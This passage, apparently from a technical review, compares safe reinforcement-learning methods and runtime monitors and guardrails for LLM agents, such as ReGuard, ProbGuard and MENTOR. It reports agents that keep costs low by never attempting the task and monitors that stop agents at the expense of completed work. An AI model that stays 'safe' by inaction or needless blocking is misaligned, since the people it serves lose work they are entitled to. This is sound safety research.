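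| Compared with | Map | Fewer violations, critic learned online | Fewer violations, pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same options, no shield | large | 87% | close to zero violations remained |
| Same options, Lagrangian | large | 83% | close to zero violations remained |
| Same options, Lagrangian | small | 80% | 99% |
| Shield that checks one step | small | 75% | 98% |

In the tuning runs, the chosen Lagrangian settings averaged 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the small one. Reductions of 83% and 80% would leave roughly 130 and 15, so an agent that learns its critic online still hits pedestrians. The pretrained figures look much better, but violations probably also occurred during pretraining, and the counts don't appear to include them.

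The tuning runs also show that an agent can have few violations without doing the task. On the large map, the agent with a penalty in its reward never reached the goal at any of the six penalties tried, from 0.1 to 1. A Lagrangian agent with a cost limit of 0 and a fast-moving multiplier cut its violations to 206, but it never reached the goal either.

The shield leads partly because it has correct rules and noise-free sensors that detect a pedestrian in the next cell, whereas the Lagrangian agent learns about pedestrians from the cost signal it receives when it hits them. The one-step shield has the same rules but is limited to single actions. No baseline combined the options with a one-step shield, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of looking further ahead from those of having ready-made routines.

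### Low cost without reaching the target

Pan and colleagues want an agent to reach its target safely with probability at least p and to do so at the lowest cost. Their certificate for the reach-avoid probability is a function V that satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ × average of V(s′) } }

Here g is −M in the target set and positive elsewhere, while h is M in the forbidden set and −M elsewhere, for some positive number M. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever V(s) is negative, the reach-avoid probability is at least −V(s)/M. For the delivery robot with γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.72 for the shortcut, where the true probability is 0.9, and 0.778 for the detour followed by "proceed", where the true probability is 0.98. The bounds are loose, but they rank the detour first, which ordinary discounting of successes did not, because a fall now lowers a route's score instead of adding zero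 to it.

Their algorithm, RAPCPO, is inspired by the certificate, but it trains on the version of this value that corrects for delay, which is no longer a certified bound. The experiments therefore do not test the certificate itself.

They set p to 0.5 and compared RAPCPO with five methods on simulated robots and aircraft. Besides PPO with a fixed penalty, these were RC-PPO, RESPO, Sauté RL and CPPO, which limits the average cost of the worst runs. Pan and colleagues published the average cost of successful runs, of failed runs and of all runs together. Those three numbers imply what share of runs succeeded:

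| Method | Point robot: average cost | Point robot: implied success | Hopper: average cost | Hopper: implied success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 236.2 | 72% | 106.5 | 85% |
| RESPO | 132.6 | 80% | 73.4 | 95% |
| RC-PPO | 108.3 | 76% | 65.2 | 92% |
| CPPO | 97.4 | 45% | 68.8 | 52% |
| Sauté RL | 73.6 | 39% | 56.9 | 43% |
| RAPCPO | 61.5 | 79% | 43.2 | 91% |

Sauté RL had the second-lowest cost on both tasks, but it failed in more than half of its runs. Pan and colleagues explain that Sauté RL and CPPO often kept costs low by staying in safe regions without finishing the task. RESPO succeeded about as often as RAPCPO, or slightly more often, but its cost was roughly twice as high.

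The comparison disadvantaged the methods with a cost limit, because Pan and colleagues set that limit to RAPCPO's average cost. Sauté RL applies the limit to every run, and RAPCPO's own failed runs exceeded it. A looser limit might have let Sauté RL finish more often.

RAPCPO can also learn a policy that doesn't attempt the task. On Hopper with p = 0, it learned to stay almost still at minimal cost. Settings from 0.1 to 0.7 all produced high success rates at a moderate extra cost, and higher settings raised the cost sharply for little gain. In practice, p behaved more like a tuning weight than a required probability.

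### When the shield is one of the actions

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) divides the agent into two controllers. The emergency controller tries to make the probability of survival decay as slowly as possible, assuming the regular controller makes the worst choice. This decay rate comes from the same kind of leading eigenvalue that EigenSafe uses. The regular controller minimises the average cost per step, using transition probabilities adjusted as if the run never left the safe states.

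They compared this method with RCRL and RESPO on a 5 × 5 grid with three hazardous cells and on a simplified version of the car's goal task with 169 safe states. In both tasks, the agent picks a direction and one of two modes, "Normal" or "Shield". In Shield mode, the agent stays where it is if its move would lead into a hazard, but its chance of moving in the chosen direction is 0.6 instead of 0.7.

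All methods used the same actions and the same 100 seeds. After training, Lin and colleagues calculated each policy's probability of reaching the goal and its probability of reaching an unsafe state within 60 decisions. Their method's probability of reaching an unsafe state was exactly zero on both tasks. RCRL and RESPO had high probabilities of reaching an unsafe state and reached the goal less often.

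Luck is not a plausible explanation for the results, because the experiment used many seeds and a calculation instead of test runs. But any policy that always selects Shield is safe, so the experiment tests whether a learner finds that option. Real robots seldom have an option that rules out every accident. Both tasks are also random, although RCRL assumes a deterministic system.

The figure of zero also excludes training. During training, the agent explores by picking a mode at random with probability 0.1, so even a fully trained agent runs in Normal mode for about 5% of its training steps. Lin and colleagues state that their safety guarantee doesn't cover this exploration.

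### How far the results carry over

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulator and tested no algorithm of their own, so they had less stake in the outcome than the researchers behind the other studies. They trained seven safe learning methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. They counted a method as safe in a setting if its final policy had an average cost below 25 per episode. The winner in each setting was the safe method that earned the most reward.

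| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe in | Settings won, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with costs | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | multiplier with trend and history | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | remaining budget in the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | limited policy updates | 83% | 6 |
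| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |

No method dominated. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest but rarely earned high rewards. More troubling, the results disagree with the ProSh experiments, where PPO-Sauté was consistently safe and FOCOPS consistently unsafe. In CRAX, PPO-Sauté behaved much like plain PPO on most tasks, and FOCOPS was safe in most settings. The tasks, cost limits and implementations all differ, and any of these differences could be the reason. Beating PPO-Sauté in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a method would beat it elsewhere.

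Ordinary training settings matter as much as the safety method. On a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues changed only the PPO parameter that limits the size of policy updates. This raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. A researcher can accidentally produce a gap that large by tuning a new method carefully and leaving its competitors at their defaults.

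They also measured how misleading results from a few seeds can be. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean score in each direction with two seeds, about 40% with three (the number used in the ProSh experiments), and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from twenty because the first few runs happened to agree, so a small error bar from a few seeds may be due to chance.

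Cost limits also vary. *SB-TRPO* (2025) ran its baselines on Safety Gymnasium with a limit of 0, ProSh's tests used 5 and 10, and CRAX used 25. If each step in a hazard costs 1, a robot that spends 24 steps of every episode in hazards is safe by CRAX's standard. Reward curves can also be misleading. In *CAPSULE*'s (2026) tests, a Lagrangian method collected more reward on Hopper because it ignored the constraint, and it had the most violations of any method there.

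CRAX has no shields that use a model, so its results can't show how much a model helps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which have no model, with shields that know the exact dynamics and with a shield that learns the dynamics from data. The learned shield had no violations once its model was well calibrated, but it allowed some early in training, when prior knowledge makes the most difference. A score for the final policy doesn't include those early violations.

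*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter test. It trains each method with ten seeds and tests the ten resulting policies over a total of 10,000 episodes, counting an episode as safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint. It also reports the largest single violation, which an average would hide. If all 10,000 episodes are safe, the average failure probability of the ten policies is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The test doesn't cover training, so a method that violated the constraints many times while learning could still pass.

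## Safety functions for language models

The agents in those experiments chose steering angles, motor forces or moves on a grid. Researchers have recently begun to apply the same safety functions to language models, whose actions are words, both when the models write text and when they use software tools.

### What the states, actions and failures are

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each transition appends the token to the state, so the transition model is known exactly, which is rarely true for a robot. An algorithm can also try a continuation and discard it before anyone reads it.

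The forbidden set is harder to define for language models, because nobody can list all harmful texts. Ji and colleagues use other models to judge the responses. One assigns a safety cost to each partial response, and a response fails if its total cost exceeds a budget. Another scores how helpful the finished response is, and this score serves as the reward.

Papers on agents that book flights or edit files typically use a partially observable MDP. In *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), for example, each action is a text reply or a tool call. The state includes the outside world, such as a bank balance, and the agent sees only part of it. The agent cannot take back a payment the way it can discard a draft, but a program can often check directly for a failure, such as an overdrawn account. The target set usually contains the states in which the task is complete.

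The guarantees for robots relied on a known or bounded model of the dynamics, a correct label for the forbidden set and a backup action that is always available. The first condition holds in text generation, and the second can hold in tool use.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Guardrails are filters around a deployed model, and most block outputs they classify as unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that blocking can itself cause harm. If a driving agent refuses to steer a moving car, the car may hit an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

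The designer uses a margin function to define failure by outcomes instead of wording. The margin could be the budget minus the cart total for a shopping agent, or the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for a driving agent. ReGuard learns the Hamilton-Jacobi safety value, which is the largest minimum margin that any policy can achieve, using the discounted backup that Fisac and colleagues introduced.

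ReGuard is itself a small language model, with about one billion parameters, that reads a text description of the situation. A language model scores every possible next token, and these scores normally determine each token's probability. Pandya and colleagues train the model so that the scores become safety values. If an action consists of several tokens, the world changes only after the last one, so the earlier tokens leave the margin unchanged and incur no discount. Most of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary would produce gibberish, so the algorithm considers only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the original model's probability.

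At run time, ReGuard allows the agent's proposed action if that action's safety value is positive, and otherwise substitutes its own. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so one guardrail can protect several agents.

In the main test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two fixed obstacles, and the model chose whether to steer left, right or straight. The table shows results when each model did all the driving:

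| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on another model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The third row is a fairer comparison than the GPT models, which had no training on this task. Its training labels came from a language model that judged whether each action would keep the car safe. With labels from the exact controller instead, the same training method reached 81.9%, so label quality accounts for most of the difference.

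ReGuard was less reliable at recognising danger than at driving. It overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the proposed actions that led to failure even though ReGuard took over afterwards.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise other driving agents and compared it with Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier that they retrained to predict whether the next step would be a failure. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm. It didn't help the car reach the goal more often, and adding a good recovery policy barely improved the success rate because the alarm came when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every agent it supervised.

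In the shopping test, the model had to bring a cart below 50 dollars before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, while an untrained Llama model with eight billion parameters succeeded with five. With so few carts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that listened only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so the experiment tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the safe action.

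Pandya and colleagues write that they "do not provide formal guarantees" that the guardrail will always enforce safety, but suggest that conformal prediction could add some guarantees after training. Their margin labels are correct because the simulator supplies the true distances and prices, but many real tasks have no such simulator. ReGuard can always propose an action, but no action is safe once the car can no longer avoid failure.

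### A safety budget for each response

Ji and colleagues adapt Sauté RL, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches among its possible responses. It samples several blocks of tokens and continues from the best ones. A critic uses the model's internal activations to predict whether any budget will remain at the end and how helpful the finished response will be. If the critic predicts that the budget will run out, the block gets a large penalty.

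"Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time" proves that Sauté RL's guarantee carries over to language models. The optimal policy stays within the safety budget with probability 1, as long as at least one response to the prompt does. A very short reply often meets this condition, and one of the methods the paper compares against produced very short replies that were safe but unhelpful.

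The theorem covers the optimal policy under an infinite penalty, whereas InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty, a learned critic and a limited number of samples. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine how many samples the search needs. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of test responses within the budget on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training.

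Both figures rely on the same kind of cost model that defines the constraint. If that model fails to detect a harmful text, the text counts as safe in both the theorem and the test. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model produce harmful output) to future work.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) limits the average cost instead. It estimates a Lagrange multiplier on a small calibration set and uses the multiplier to adjust the scores of candidate responses. The paper describes its token-by-token version as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

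### Filtering tokens by the chance of a safe ending

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability instead of a budget. Its value V is the probability that the unmodified model will finish the current partial response safely. The filter permits a token only if V is at least a threshold c once the token is added.

If the values are exact, every partial response the filter permits has a probability of at least c of ending safely when the filter stays in use. The value before a token is chosen is the average of the values after each possible token, so removing low-value tokens cannot lower the average. The filtered model is therefore at least as safe as the unmodified model for which the values were computed. The threshold shield did not guarantee this because it was based on the safest continuation.

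Einbinder and colleagues assume that some token is always permitted. If the values are exact, this assumption is needed only for the first token. If V is at least c after one token, at least one possible next token must also have a value of at least c, because V is the average of the next tokens' values.

They also bound how often the filter changes a response that would have been safe anyway:

share of safe responses changed ≤ c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

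Here p is the probability that the unmodified model responds safely to a prompt, and the average is over prompts for which the response was safe. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the bound is about 11% for c = 0.5 and 44% for c = 0.8.

In practice, a small classifier estimates V from the model's activations. Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold with held-out safe responses, which restores a bound on unnecessary changes but not the minimum probability of a safe ending. If all sampled tokens fall below the threshold, the algorithm uses the one with the highest estimate, which may still be unsafe.

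On three datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. At the settings used, it could change up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses, respectively. A language model both labeled the training data and judged the results, so any systematic errors in its judgments would affect both.

Other researchers define safe regions for the model's internal activations. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) introduced reachability analysis to language-model safety. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the activations may approach the edge of the safe region. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that the activations can still come arbitrarily close to the edge, where a small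 modelling error matters. They prove that their controller keeps a minimum distance from the edge under stated conditions, and they illustrate it on a small transformer. A classifier defines the safe region, so the proof doesn't rule out harmful texts that the classifier misses.

### Predicting an agent's failures with a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, estimates the probability that an agent will eventually reach an unsafe state. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The program records runs of the agent, counts transitions between combinations of these facts and builds a Markov chain from the counts. A model checker then calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state, which is 1 minus the safety function of the agent's own policy, without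 a target set.

When the probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
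| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs, but it also kept the agent from finishing most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent instead preserved far more of its usefulness, but the agent can ignore a warning, so no backup action is guaranteed. Stopping isn't always safe either, for example when the stove is on.

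Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is close to the true one. They calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. They used 30 per task and state that they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the chains. Even with enough runs, an estimate of 0.9 could correspond to a true probability of 0.8.

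The proof also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything about the past that affects the future. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not cover misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction". A warning can change the agent's behaviour, and the chain then no longer describes that behaviour.

A second test used self-driving software that contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor gave its earliest warning, 38.66 seconds before a violation, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

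In August 2026, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) included only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard. Newer work tries to strengthen the guarantee. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds a filter from logs that caps the probability of an unsafe outcome during a task of limited length. The cap holds for any agent that respects the filter, so engineers don't have to certify each new language model. As with robust shielding, the method can estimate unknown probabilities, but engineers must still supply the possible outcomes of every tool call and the facts that make the process Markov.

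*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) addresses uncertain labels. Suppose an email would leak private data only if its attachment is confidential and its recipient is an outsider, and a classifier gives each condition a probability of 0.3. The risk of a leak is 0.09 if the conditions are independent, but 0.3 if they always occur together. The paper's method calculates an upper bound on the risk without assuming independence.

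### Shields for tool calls

Some rules, such as "check the customer's identity before opening the account", can be enforced without probabilities. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) does this while the model writes a tool call, and reports complete compliance in retail and airline tasks.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a strict shield from a manual written in ordinary language. One language model translates the manual into temporal logic, another writes test cases, and a third resolves disagreements. The program then solves a game between the agent and its environment, as in the hot water tank example. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, the shield blocks it and suggests a permitted one. The shield also prevents the agent from finishing before it has completed every required step, unless it has reached a limit on the number of calls. This requirement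 addresses the problem of the robot that stays safe by waiting at the dock.

The main measure was the probability that an agent complies in all five attempts at a task. For GPT-5.4 mini, the shield raised this from 62% to 77% on one set of tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the retail figure rose only from 23% to 26%, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Llama 3.1 improved from 0% to 76% on banking tasks.

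A shield that blocks every forbidden call can still fail if the translated rules are wrong. Another language model, which converts free-text tool outputs into the facts that the rules refer to, can also make mistakes. Anand and colleagues write that agreement between the rules and the test cases "does not prove that it captures every requirement correctly".
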